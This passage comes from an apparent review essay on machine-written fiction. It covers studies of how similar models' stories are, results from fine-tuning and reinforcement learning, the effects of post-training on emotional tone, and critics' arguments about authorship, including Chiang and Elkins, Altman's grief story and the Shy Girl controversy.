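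Most requests for a story say more than that, and whether the resulting stories count as similar then depends on the baseline, the level of similarity a researcher treats as normal. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 paper in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang's team used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match. They treated scores above 0.8 as convergence and noted that answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2.

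Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that baseline of unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

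Nobody in this dispute has a good human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that models had written most of the responses and left them out.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how much different models' answers differ with how much one model's repeated answers differ. On its scale, 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than one model's repeated answers do, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers. Eighteen models scored 0.905 for overall meaning but 0.341 on a measure of shared wording. The prompts were general questions, so the results may not apply to fiction.

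### The Residual Convergence Index

Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, applied a stricter baseline to 51,240 machine-written stories from StoryScope, for which five models each wrote one story for each of 10,248 prompts. Payam compared the stories on 213 of StoryScope's questions, on topics such as character, plot and time, leaving out those on style and setting. The distance between two stories is 0 if all their answers match and approaches 1 as the answers diverge.

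For each pair of models, such as GPT and Claude, Payam measured two distances. The same-prompt distance is between GPT's story and Claude's story from one prompt. The matched distance is between that GPT story and Claude's stories from the three other prompts closest in meaning. The index is the proportion by which sharing the exact prompt reduces the distance:

RCI = (matched distance − same-prompt distance) ÷ matched distance

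If the matched distance is 0.40 and the same-prompt distance is 0.24, the index is (0.40 − 0.24) ÷ 0.40 = 0.40. Payam's average index was 0.409, with values from 0.326 for time to 0.526 for narrative perspective. Excluding the questions most closely related to each prompt's wording, about two per prompt, lowered the average only to 0.406.

The index separates the effect of a shared prompt from the effect of a roughly similar one, but it can't show how much of the similarity comes from the prompt's instructions and how much from the models' shared way of following them. Five human writers following the same instructions would probably also produce a positive index, but StoryScope has no human stories written from its prompts to test this.

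The index also misses habits that models show whatever the prompt. Suppose all five models always conveyed fear through a tightening chest. Their stories would match on that question whether the prompts were the same or different, so it would add nothing to either distance. Many such questions would shrink both distances in the same proportion and leave the index unchanged. A value of 0.41 therefore doesn't mean that machine stories are 41 percent alike, and a low value wouldn't show that they are varied.

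Closer matches between prompts gave lower values:

| Comparison prompts | Prompts included | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest | 10,248 | 0.406 |
| Nearest one | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| Nearest one, similarity at least 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| Nearest one, similarity at least 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| Nearest one, similarity at least 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

One would expect this if much of the 0.41 came from details in the prompts. Payam doesn't extrapolate to see whether the index would reach zero, because the stricter rows also contain different prompts. The matching was also loose. In an AI-assisted check of 360 matched pairs, only two had prompts for nearly the same story.

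Thennal D K and Hatzel's test is better evidence of sameness because all three stories in a set came from one premise and some of the writers were people. The premise alone therefore can't explain why machine stories were more similar to each other than to human ones.

### New labels for 400 stories

Gemini produced StoryScope's answers, and Payam checked how much the index depended on them. The check used 14 questions and 400 stories, from 40 prompts and their 40 nearest matches. Payam reviewed AI-assisted draft labels against each story without knowing its prompt or which model had written it.

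| | StoryScope's labels | Payam's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt distance | 0.138 | 0.320 |
| Matched distance | 0.253 | 0.404 |
| Index (average of 40 separate values) | 0.380 | 0.187 |

With Payam's labels, the index halved but stayed clearly above zero. Stories also looked more different from each other, whether or not they shared a prompt. Inconsistent labelling would have this effect, because random errors create differences. Gemini could also have defaulted to typical answers and missed real differences. The comparison doesn't show which set of labels is better, and Payam was the only person labelling.

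The two sets agreed on whether a story is in the first or third person in 85.5 percent of cases. They agreed on the main technique for conveying inner life in only 35.0 percent, on how fully the ending resolves the story in 34.5 percent, and on how much initiative the protagonist takes in 28.5 percent. Russell and colleagues had found much closer agreement between Gemini and two people, but their comparison covered only 12 stories.

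These disagreements concern the qualities on which StoryScope's human and machine stories seemed to differ. The differences could still hold if Gemini made the same errors on both groups, but Payam relabelled no human stories, so this has not been checked.

### Judging one story among many

Resembling other stories doesn't make a story shallower. A son who feels both relief and guilt at his father's funeral has mixed feelings, even if many other stories describe the same reaction.

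Sameness matters more for emotional coherence, which requires feelings to follow from events. Suppose a model writes twenty stories about a son at his father's funeral. The father is cruel in some and loving in others, and in one the son never met him, but in all twenty the son feels relief, then guilt, then peace. A story about a cruel father seems perceptive when read alone, but finding the same feelings in a story about a loving father makes it seem to fit its events by luck.

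Barrett's measure of emotional granularity compares one person's feelings across many events, and researchers could compare a model's characters across many stories in the same way. The similarity studies don't do this directly. Thennal D K and Hatzel's annotators compared themes, events and outcomes, so two stories with the same plot but different feelings could count as close. Brei and colleagues found that machine protagonists were more often stylised, or close to a familiar type. This is a hint that their feelings may also be similar across stories, because a familiar type, such as the wise old man or the grieving widow, comes with a standard set of feelings.

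The number of machine stories a judge has read will also affect the verdict. Xu and colleagues think this explains some of the conflict between earlier studies, because a plot can seem original to a newcomer and banal to someone who has read it ten times. This would fit the opposite verdicts on the five-sentence stories, since the two groups of raters had read very different numbers of them. Researchers could test the idea by giving some readers one story from a model and others that story plus nine more from the same prompt, then asking both groups to rate the shared story.

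## Whether newer models, prompting or further training change the result

Stories about Elias and his lighthouse appear when someone asks a model to "write a story" and adds nothing else. This default output is weak evidence of what the same model could write with a detailed brief or further training on good fiction. Prompting can help. GPT-4, for example, wrote more suspenseful plots when it planned the turning points first. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the model itself, and it has reversed expert readers' judgments.

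### Training a model on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, compares the two methods in a contest where MFA-trained writers and language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, the human writers and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's voice and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage. The human writers had unlimited time and earned $75 per passage.

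For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each, leaving out the passages used in the test. The MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and the 516 general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often readers chose the machine passage:

| Readers | Question | Models with the brief only | GPT-4o trained on the author |
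|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The researchers report most of these results as odds ratios, and the first column of percentages is calculated from them. Odds ratios can make a preference look bigger than it is. After training, the odds ratio for MFA readers on style is 8.16, which means they chose the machine's writing about 74% of the time, or about three times as often as the human's. The odds ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the machine (74 to 26, or about 2.8) by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74, or about 0.35).

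The experts' reversal on writing quality is also the least certain of the four. It rests on 270 judgments of 30 machine passages, and the plausible range for the machine's share is about 52 to 63 percent. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who seem to describe the same experiment, report that the experts preferred the trained model 62 percent of the time. In interviews afterwards, some of the writers said that learning they had preferred the machine shook their confidence in their own taste.

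The second column covers fewer authors and only one model, so the two columns differ in more than the training. For the 30 authors who had both kinds of machine passage, training raised the machine's share by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text to train on. The median cost was $81 per author.

Training changed automatic detection even more than readers' preferences. Pangram's detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 percent of those from the trained models. For GPTZero, a second detector, the figures were 91 percent and zero. Before training, the MFA readers tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that link. After training, the link nearly disappeared. So at least part of what experts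 dislike is a default style that training can remove. Lower detection rates don't measure literary merit, though, because a detector can miss any prose that departs from that style.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can lead models to reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books word for word. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon checked for this and found little overlap between the machine-written passages and the original authors' text, so readers were probably not just preferring Rushdie's own sentences.

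### Style without a story

The brief had already settled who was in the scene and what happened, so imitating an author's style in an excerpt did not require the model to construct a psychologically complex story. For the end of Carver's "Cathedral", for example, the brief would include the detail that the husband keeps his eyes shut while the blind man's hand rides on his. The model would have to write the prose, but not invent the marriage, the husband's defensiveness or the evening that makes his change believable.

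In a 450-word passage, a writer also can't make a feeling follow from an event twenty pages earlier. The readers judged style and writing quality, so a passage could win without giving its character any mixed emotions. The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they were imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show how the trained models would do against those writers' own fiction.

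*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model matched the style of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did, according to an automatic measure. Its stories were still often incomplete. Russell and colleagues found that light stylistic editing leaves a model's habits of plot and character in place. Training on an author's complete works goes deeper than editing, so it might change those habits, but we can't tell from preferences between excerpts whether it does.

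### Human stories as a reference point

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on whole stories. The model writes several stories from one prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The model learns little when the scores are nearly equal, so *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) added a published human story to each group of five machine-written ones.

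The training signal for the human story is

0.4 × (human story's score − machine average) ÷ spread of the machine scores

Suppose the five machine stories average 50 with a typical spread of 5, and the human story scores 70. Its signal is 0.4 × 20 ÷ 5 = 1.6. A machine story that scored 55 gets (55 − 50) ÷ 5 = 1. The human story therefore pulls harder than a fairly good machine story, even though the factor of 0.4 weakens it. (The factor starts at zero and rises over the first 15 steps.)

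The researchers used 1,388 stories by 431 authors from anthologies, none longer than 4,000 words, and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. Its rubric awards up to 100 points for strengths such as character depth and emotional richness, and subtracts points for faults such as predictability and over-explanation, so a bad story can score below zero. For the final test, GPT-5.4 scored stories from 180 new prompts with the same rubric:

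| Writer | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Trained directly to reproduce the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Published human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest stories. Each version was trained only once, so the 2.4-point gap could be due to chance.

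Training the Qwen model directly on the stories failed badly. It wrote much more than the prompts asked for, and the writing was worse. The same general approach had worked with GPT-4o on single authors, but the two cases differ in many ways. The Qwen model is probably far smaller, and it had to learn from complete stories by hundreds of authors instead of short excerpts by one author.

Two people read a sample of the results without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5 percent of comparisons with the original and 51.2 percent with a Qwen model three times its size, a tie. The readers didn't compare the versions trained with and without human stories, or compare any model's writing with human fiction. The sample also included a nonfiction prompt, which asked for the research background to a supermarket's management software. Both readers found strengths in a story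 about a hacker on a first date, but one called it incoherent, and the other noticed that it gave the man an inner life but showed almost nothing of the date.

In head-to-head comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings implied that the trained model would beat the larger Qwen model about 68 percent of the time, whereas human readers had rated the two as tied. This is expected, because the training rewarded output that Gemini 3 Flash scored highly. The judge and the readers saw responses to different prompts, so the gap between their results is only approximate.

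Other groups have trained the judge on stories before using it. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a judge trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many with a human story as the preferred one. In early trials, the judge learned too little from direct pairings of human and machine stories. The researchers think the large gap in quality and surface differences made the stories too easy to tell apart. A judge that learns only to recognise machine prose can't help a model improve its characters. The judge in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) agreed with human judgments of creativity 68 percent of the time. A model trained with such a judge will learn some of its mistakes.

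### Does post-training make stories positive and tidy?

Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people may like pleasant, clear answers. This could explain the cheerful plots and settled endings of machine fiction. Testing the idea requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, but few companies publish both versions.

*Narrative Flattening* uses OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released it at four stages. The first version has only learned to predict text. The developers then trained it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and last on tasks with checkable solutions. Each version continued the same human stories, and a program labelled every sentence with its main emotion. For the *New Yorker* stories, the shares were roughly:

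| Main emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Before post-training | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Before post-training, the model wrote melodrama. Afterwards, its fiction was much calmer than the human authors' fiction. Warmth and sadness stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training, so the fiction became bland rather than cheerful. This doesn't support the idea that post-training makes fiction positive, at least sentence by sentence, though a plot told in neutral sentences can still end happily.

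The evidence on tidiness is better. Human stories alternate between staying on a subject and jumping away from it, and the researchers measured how uneven these steps were. The steps in the model's stories were 8 percent less uneven than those in human stories before post-training, and 22 percent less uneven by the third stage, when the model had learned from pairs of answers. The last stage made no further difference. The model's range of styles also narrowed, from about six times as much variation as the human stories in the first version to about half as much as the human stories in the last.

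The finding that post-training overshoots the human level may be partly peculiar to OLMo. The researchers also measured the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity sentences in three other models before and after post-training. On *New Yorker* stories, it fell from 68 to 39 percent for Qwen, from 68 to 35 for Llama and from 55 to 33 for Gemma, compared with 41 percent for the human authors. All three models ended up slightly below the human figure, but much closer to it than before.

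The program allowed only one emotion per sentence, so it could not detect relief and grief together. No readers took part. The first two stages are also harder to compare because the untuned model continued the text without an instruction, while the others were told to.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 models on stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. At each sentence, a model was given the story so far and wrote the next sentence, then scored how surprising its own sentence and the author's were. For most models without post-training, the author's sentence was a little over twice as surprising. Post-training usually widened the gap, from 2.2 to 3.9 times for the smallest Gemma model and from 2.2 to 3.0 for OLMo 3 32B, but it barely changed the gap for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small.

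A model tends to assign high probability to its own sentences, which inflates all of these ratios. Sui therefore relies more on a measure of how strongly a sentence depends on the story before it. On that measure, post-training widened the gap in the *New Yorker* results for seven of the eleven models tested with and without it, narrowed it for three and left one unchanged. Post-training clearly makes word choice more predictable, but its effect on how strongly sentences depend on the preceding story is less consistent.

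Sui also found that a judge trained on professional writers' preferences gave better marks to more surprising passages, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in quality. Post-training also widened the gap less in larger models, by 8 percent in the largest model of one OLMo family compared with 38 percent in the smallest. The strongest commercial models are probably much larger still, so the effect may be smaller in them.

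Hamilton and Mimno's stage-by-stage count of stock words in OLMo 3's post-training data gives a clue about which stage causes the narrowing. The share of stories containing one of the words was 3.0 percent in the example answers, 8.0 percent in the preferred answers of the next stage and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. Something in the training must amplify these small shares, but nobody has yet changed one stage at a time to find out what.

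### How much emotion models see in training

Pretraining could be the cause instead, if models rarely see characters with inner lives. Johnson and colleagues applied their five-point ratings to about 13 million passages from Dolma, a pretraining dataset. The average scores for perspective, emotion, thought and conflict were close to 1, the lowest score. Passages from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, scored higher for perspective and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Perspective, emotion and thought had an average correlation of 0.75. The researchers deliberately chose passages that were more narrative than Dolma's average, so the dataset as a whole would probably score even lower.

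Even with a low average, the training data could contain many detailed descriptions of inner life. If they made up just 1 percent of Dolma's three trillion tokens, that would be 30 billion tokens, or the length of more than 200,000 novels. A model that had seen too little emotion would also be unlikely to write too much of it, as OLMo did before post-training. Johnson and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. They suggest training models on different mixtures of text and comparing the fiction, which would test the idea directly. Drawing more text from Reddit might add perspective and emotion but reduce the sense of place.

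### The strongest current models

Rajendhran and colleagues tested leading models from early 2026 as well as the small one they trained. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.4 on their rubric, above the 68.7 for published human stories, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.5. GPT-5.4 outscored the human stories by 76.9 to 68.1 at lengths of up to 4,000 words, but scored lower, 59.5 to 71.4, at 8,000 to 12,000 words.

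GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it rated its own stories. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, GPT-5.4 still came first, with ratings that imply it would beat a human story about 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was level with the human stories. The two judges come from different companies and both ranked GPT-5.4 first, but model judges tend to have similar preferences, and this comparison involved no human judges. Some of the same researchers had found that model-written stories, including GPT-5.4's, tend to state their themes outright. Their rubric deducts points for over-explanation, but either the judges detected little of it or other strengths outweighed it.

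OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models, and their announcements emphasise uses other than fiction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights coding, reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a model for professional work. The Chinese technology site ifanr tried Astra in November and judged it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing (*深度实测 GPT-6.2*, 2026). This is one reviewer's opinion of its writing in general, and the review did not compare it with human stories.

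Much of the best-known evidence is older than that:

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Experts prefer *New Yorker* stories (*Art or Artifice?*) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 |
| Critics prefer a novelist's synopses (*Pron vs Prompt*) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Students' stories absorb readers slightly more (Appel and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 |
| Crises come early and few plots end badly (Tian and colleagues) | GPT-4 |
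| Emotional scores fall below pulp fiction (Wang and Zhou) | Small open models from about 2024 |
| Training on an author's books wins over experts (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon) | GPT-4o |
| Feeling shown through the body, stated themes, single plots (Russell and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |
| Machine stories resemble one another (Thennal D K and Hatzel) | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and smaller models |

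Findings about older models can still apply to newer ones. Models from 2023 through early 2026 tended to spell out a story's meaning, so current models probably do too. Older findings of incoherence are less likely to hold, because GPT-5 contradicted itself far less often in long stories than GPT-4o did. Readers also mildly preferred GPT-5's stories.

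## Whether fiction needs an author who feels

Further training and fuller instructions can change how machine fiction reads, but some critics think its main weakness is that nobody with feelings wrote it. In his 2024 *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art needs a person who makes choices and has something to communicate. He accepts that computers might one day do everything people can, but he doesn't expect it within a few years or from anything like today's chatbots.

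### Choices and experience

Chiang estimates that a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices, because a writer chooses almost every word, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100. The model has to make the remaining choices. Chiang thinks it can either average the choices of earlier writers, which makes the prose bland, or mimic one writer, which makes it derivative.

Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy and isn't trying to tell anyone anything. A dog can communicate the same feeling without words. Chiang sees a novel as an act of communication too, and thinks it is new because it comes from one person's life, even if its ideas are familiar.

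The number of choices a person makes mostly shows whether they deserve credit for a work. Chiang gives the example of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that someone with such fine control could be an artist, but he can't picture an equivalent tool for novels. Still, a story's characters could have mixed and precisely drawn feelings no matter who deserves the credit.

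Chiang's claim about averaging and mimicry concerns the text itself, and the evidence on it is divided. Machine stories do cluster around the most expected version of a premise, but mimicry has worked better than Chiang's account suggests. MFA-trained readers came to prefer GPT-4o's imitations of an author to human ones once the model had been trained on that author's books. Both sets of imitations were derivative. A person can also push a model away from the average without copying anyone, by rejecting drafts and asking for changes. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI writes poor poetry but considers the reason a mystery, whereas Chiang attributes it to a limit built into the technology.

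The argument from intention is harder to apply to fiction than to greetings. A chatbot that says it is happy to see someone claims a feeling it lacks, but when Clarissa Dalloway thinks "What a lark!", Woolf isn't claiming to be delighted. Novelists also write about things they haven't lived through, as Woolf, who never fought in a war, did with the shell-shocked veteran Septimus Smith. Chiang could answer that she drew on her own breakdowns, and that a model has nothing comparable.

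Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* quotes the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who says that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". In a passage quoted by eWeek, she argues that people also learn from data, such as family, friends and reading. But family and friends differ from written data, because someone whose friend dies experiences the loss rather than only reading a description of it.

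Readers can partly judge from the text whether descriptions are enough. If an author's experience affects the writing, its absence should leave traces, such as characters who feel the same things whatever happens to them. Readers could look for those traces without knowing who wrote the story. If they found none, Chiang's argument would still explain why someone might want a human author, but it wouldn't show that the story was shallow.

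In an interview published by TU Dresden, Chiang calls generative AI "a dilution of intention" and imagines a machine that produces a new, profoundly moving image every time someone presses a button. He doubts that anyone could respond with rapture to every image. He may be right, but a visitor who saw a thousand great human paintings in one afternoon would tire as well. To show that missing intention dulls the response, one would have to compare how people respond to human and machine images shown at the same pace.

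### Taking a stance

Wang and Zhou argue more narrowly that models can learn to reproduce recognisable emotions and techniques for showing a character's mind because stories are full of them. But criticising a society or asking what gives life meaning requires the writer to take a position, which they think pattern matching can't do. They leave open whether the obstacle is the models' design or their training.

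Wang and Zhou's scores fit this theory, since machine stories trailed human ones by less on emotion than on culture and philosophy. But they offer the theory as an interpretation of those gaps, so the gaps can't also test it independently. Other explanations would fit the gaps equally well. One of their four cultural scores measures how much detail a story gives about a particular culture. The prompts gave little more than a subject, and a model that isn't told where a story takes place may not set it anywhere in particular. Naming a city and a decade in the prompt might raise the score without giving the model a stance.

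Wang and Zhou also use as evidence the pulp writers, who outscored the models on all three layers. They reason that a shortage of examples can't explain the models' low scores, because genre fiction is plentiful in training data. They add that pulp writers, however formulaic, wrote from a social position and took "stances, even conventional ones". But pulp writers differed from small language models in many other ways, including their ability to revise. Machine stories also contain conventional stances, such as the morals that end nearly all the GPT stories Beguš read.

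Wang and Zhou's last piece of evidence is how the scores correlate, but the correlations don't separate the emotional scores from the cultural and philosophical ones as their theory implies they should. The cultural and philosophical scores have the highest correlation, 0.683, which Wang and Zhou expect because both need a stance. The philosophical and emotional scores correlate almost as strongly, at 0.680. When the stories are ranked instead, the philosophical and emotional scores have the highest correlation, at 0.621, compared with 0.598 for the philosophical and cultural scores.

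A proper test would vary only the stance. One model could write from the same premises twice, once with a plain request and once with a prompt that describes the narrator's social position and convictions in detail. Critics who didn't know which was which could then score both sets. If the detailed prompts closed the gap, the models would have lacked instructions, not the ability to express a stance.

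Emotional writing probably needs a stance too. The narration of "Hills Like White Elephants" borrows the man's word "reasonably", which makes him look worse because he has spent the story pressing the woman in a reasonable tone. Much of the reader's sympathy for her depends on such quiet judgments. If the best emotional writing needs them, a model that couldn't take a stance would fall short at emotional writing too.

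### Feeling planned at several scales

Elkins argues that moving fiction coordinates emotion across its words, sentences, scenes and overall arc, and that current models do this badly. The argument does not require an author with feelings.

The idea comes from years of work on sentiment arcs. These arcs track how pleasant a book's words are, whereas the curves of Tian and colleagues track what the main character feels. Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun found strong arcs even in novels with little plot. In Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, the peaks and valleys belong to different characters, which leads Elkins to suggest that emotional shape is more basic to a novel than character or plot.

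Elkins argues that a climax is effective only if the word choice, rhythm and tone shift gradually long before it. A writer therefore needs some idea of chapter 20 while working on chapter 3, which is hard for a model that writes straight through. The model also has to handle details whose importance changes later, such as a dinner guest in a mystery who turns out to be the killer. Elkins calls this informational revaluation, and it applies to feelings as well. Suppose a late chapter revealed that Ines stopped visiting the care home after her mother took her for a thief. The half-empty visitors' book would then reflect her hurt as well as her neglect, and the earlier scene would have to make sense both ways.

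The evidence for this account is indirect. Elkins cites the flat emotional tone of one AI-assisted novella and the cheerful plots that Tian and colleagues found. Chun reports that models classified the sentiment of short texts with more than 97 percent accuracy but were much less stable at tracing the arc of a long narrative. Newer models trace arcs better, and Elkins notes that detecting an arc is a different task from writing one. None of these studies measured how well the four scales work together.

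Elkins also acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. Models improved when researchers gave them explicit plot features to follow, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced distinctive voices after training on single authors. Elkins writes that statements about what models can't do "may therefore be claims about elicitation as much as capability". Elkins expects the limits to be temporary and worries that a system that could reliably move readers could also manipulate them.

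Elkins makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a model writing straight through can't coordinate emotion across a long story. A novel that a model wrote without an outline or revision, and that matched good human novels at all four scales, would refute it. Success by a system that plans and revises would not refute it, because Elkins expects those steps to help. The second claim is that this coordination is what moves readers. An editor could test it by flattening the rhythm and word choice of a human story, leaving its scenes and ending alone, and seeing whether new readers were less moved. If they weren't, coordination would matter less than Elkins thinks.

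Either test needs a definition of coordination, which is hard to give. Coordination can't just mean that the words are sad when the scene is sad, because Hemingway's "I feel fine" would then count as a failure.

### Meaning made in reading

Reader-response critics hold that a text's meaning arises when somebody reads it. The German theorist Wolfgang Iser described literary texts as full of gaps that readers fill. On this view, an author's inner life can affect readers only through the words, so the same words would have the same effect if a machine had produced them. A reader can hear the woman's resentment in Hemingway's "fine" without knowing what he felt when he wrote it.

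The reader-response view is a good answer to the claim that machine fiction can't move people, but it has two limits. First, a strong response may owe more to the reader than to the text. Second, people report less absorption in a story when they think AI wrote it, so a reader-response critic who ignores the author's actual feelings still has to consider what readers believe about them.

Intentionalists, who tie a text's meaning to what someone meant by it, think this reply is incomplete. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand, and then sees a wave leave the next stanza. If the walker decides that this was an accident, they argue, the marks only resemble language. A reader who asks why Hemingway's characters keep saying "fine" is asking what someone was doing with the word, and that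 question may have no answer for a machine-written story.

The narrative theorists James Phelan and Stefan Iversen take a milder position in a 2025 episode of Ohio State University's podcast, Project Narrative. A model can produce the structure of a story, with events connected over time, but they think the teller's purpose determines the structure of a human story. Leslie, in the newsletter *The Ruffian*, says flatly that a story no human wrote has no purpose.

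Waves are a poor comparison for language models, however. People wrote the text a model learned from, other people shaped its habits in training, and someone asked for the story and decided to keep it. Iversen therefore finds plenty of purpose around machine stories, though not in them. Intentionalists would have to decide how much human intention a story needs, and at which stage, for every story written with a model's help.

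Experiments can show whether readers feel sympathy for a character written by a machine, but not whether that sympathy is a response to something the text means or only to something the reader has supplied.

### OpenAI's story about grief

The published case that drew the most comment from novelists is a story by an unreleased OpenAI model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted it in March 2025 with his prompt, which asked for a metafictional literary short story (one that comments on its own making) about AI and grief. *The Guardian* then published it as "A Machine-Shaped Hand". The narrator is an AI. A woman called Mila gives it the messages of Kai, a man she has lost, so that it can answer in his voice. She visits less and less, then stops. The narrator keeps reminding the reader that Mila and Kai don't exist, and suggests that its own grief is "not that I feel loss, but that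 I can never keep it".

Winterson called the story beautiful and moving, and praised its "understanding of its lack of understanding". The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) reports other writers' reactions. Kamila Shamsie said that by the third sentence she had stopped examining the text as a machine's work and was enjoying it. She said she would never have suspected AI if a student had handed it in. Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" and compared a relationship with such a writer to a bird falling in love with its reflection in a window. David Baddiel thought the story "genuinely clever" but agreed with those who heard "sound without sense" in much of it. Tracy Chevalier dismissed it as self-referential navel-gazing.

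Phelan and Iversen looked most closely at the characters, who in Iversen's words "never really leave the drawing boards". The narrator says Mila is invented before readers have any reason to care about her, so the later reminders take nothing away. Kai plants his marigolds too early every year, the frost kills them, and he shrugs that "Some things don't mind the cold." The line seems meant to show resilience, but the cold did kill the marigolds, and Phelan thinks the line makes Kai look foolish. Both found that the story handled grief badly and that its metafiction served no larger purpose. The phrase Iversen liked best, "a democracy of ghosts", turned out to come from Nabokov's novel *Pnin*.

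The literary scholar Rachele Dini was harsher in *Literature Is Not a Vibe* (2025). Dini describes sentences that approach poetry and then collapse into nonsense, and sees the story as propaganda that presents chatbots as fellow sufferers. Dini also gave the same prompt to ChatGPT-4o ten times. Most of the protagonists were women mourning dead men, and AI models narrated eight of the stories. Asked for something "REALLY DIFFERENT", ChatGPT wrote about an AI failing to finish a story about grief. Every story was about AI and grief because of the prompt, but the prompt doesn't mention a chatbot impersonating the dead.

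The story is weak evidence for either side. It is a single text, and Altman said it was the first AI writing that had really struck him, so he had presumably seen much that was less striking. These critics also all knew that a machine had written it, which could have made Harkaway see an empty room. Winterson's praise depends on that knowledge too, because a narrator that reflects on its lack of feeling is more interesting if it really has none. Even Chiang allowed, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), that using language models to write about language models might have some creative potential, though only as a niche. A story about a human family would be a harder test, since the narrator couldn't make its own lack of feeling the subject.

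### *Shy Girl* and the Commonwealth prize

The first readers of *Shy Girl* had no such warning. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel, about a young woman whom a man forces to live as his pet, in February 2025. It received positive early reviews and thousands of Goodreads ratings, according to The Washington Times (2026). In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled its American edition and stopped selling the British one. Hachette had investigated and concluded that AI generated large portions of the book, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves after accusations of AI*. Ballard denies writing the book with AI. She says an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used AI, according to For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026).

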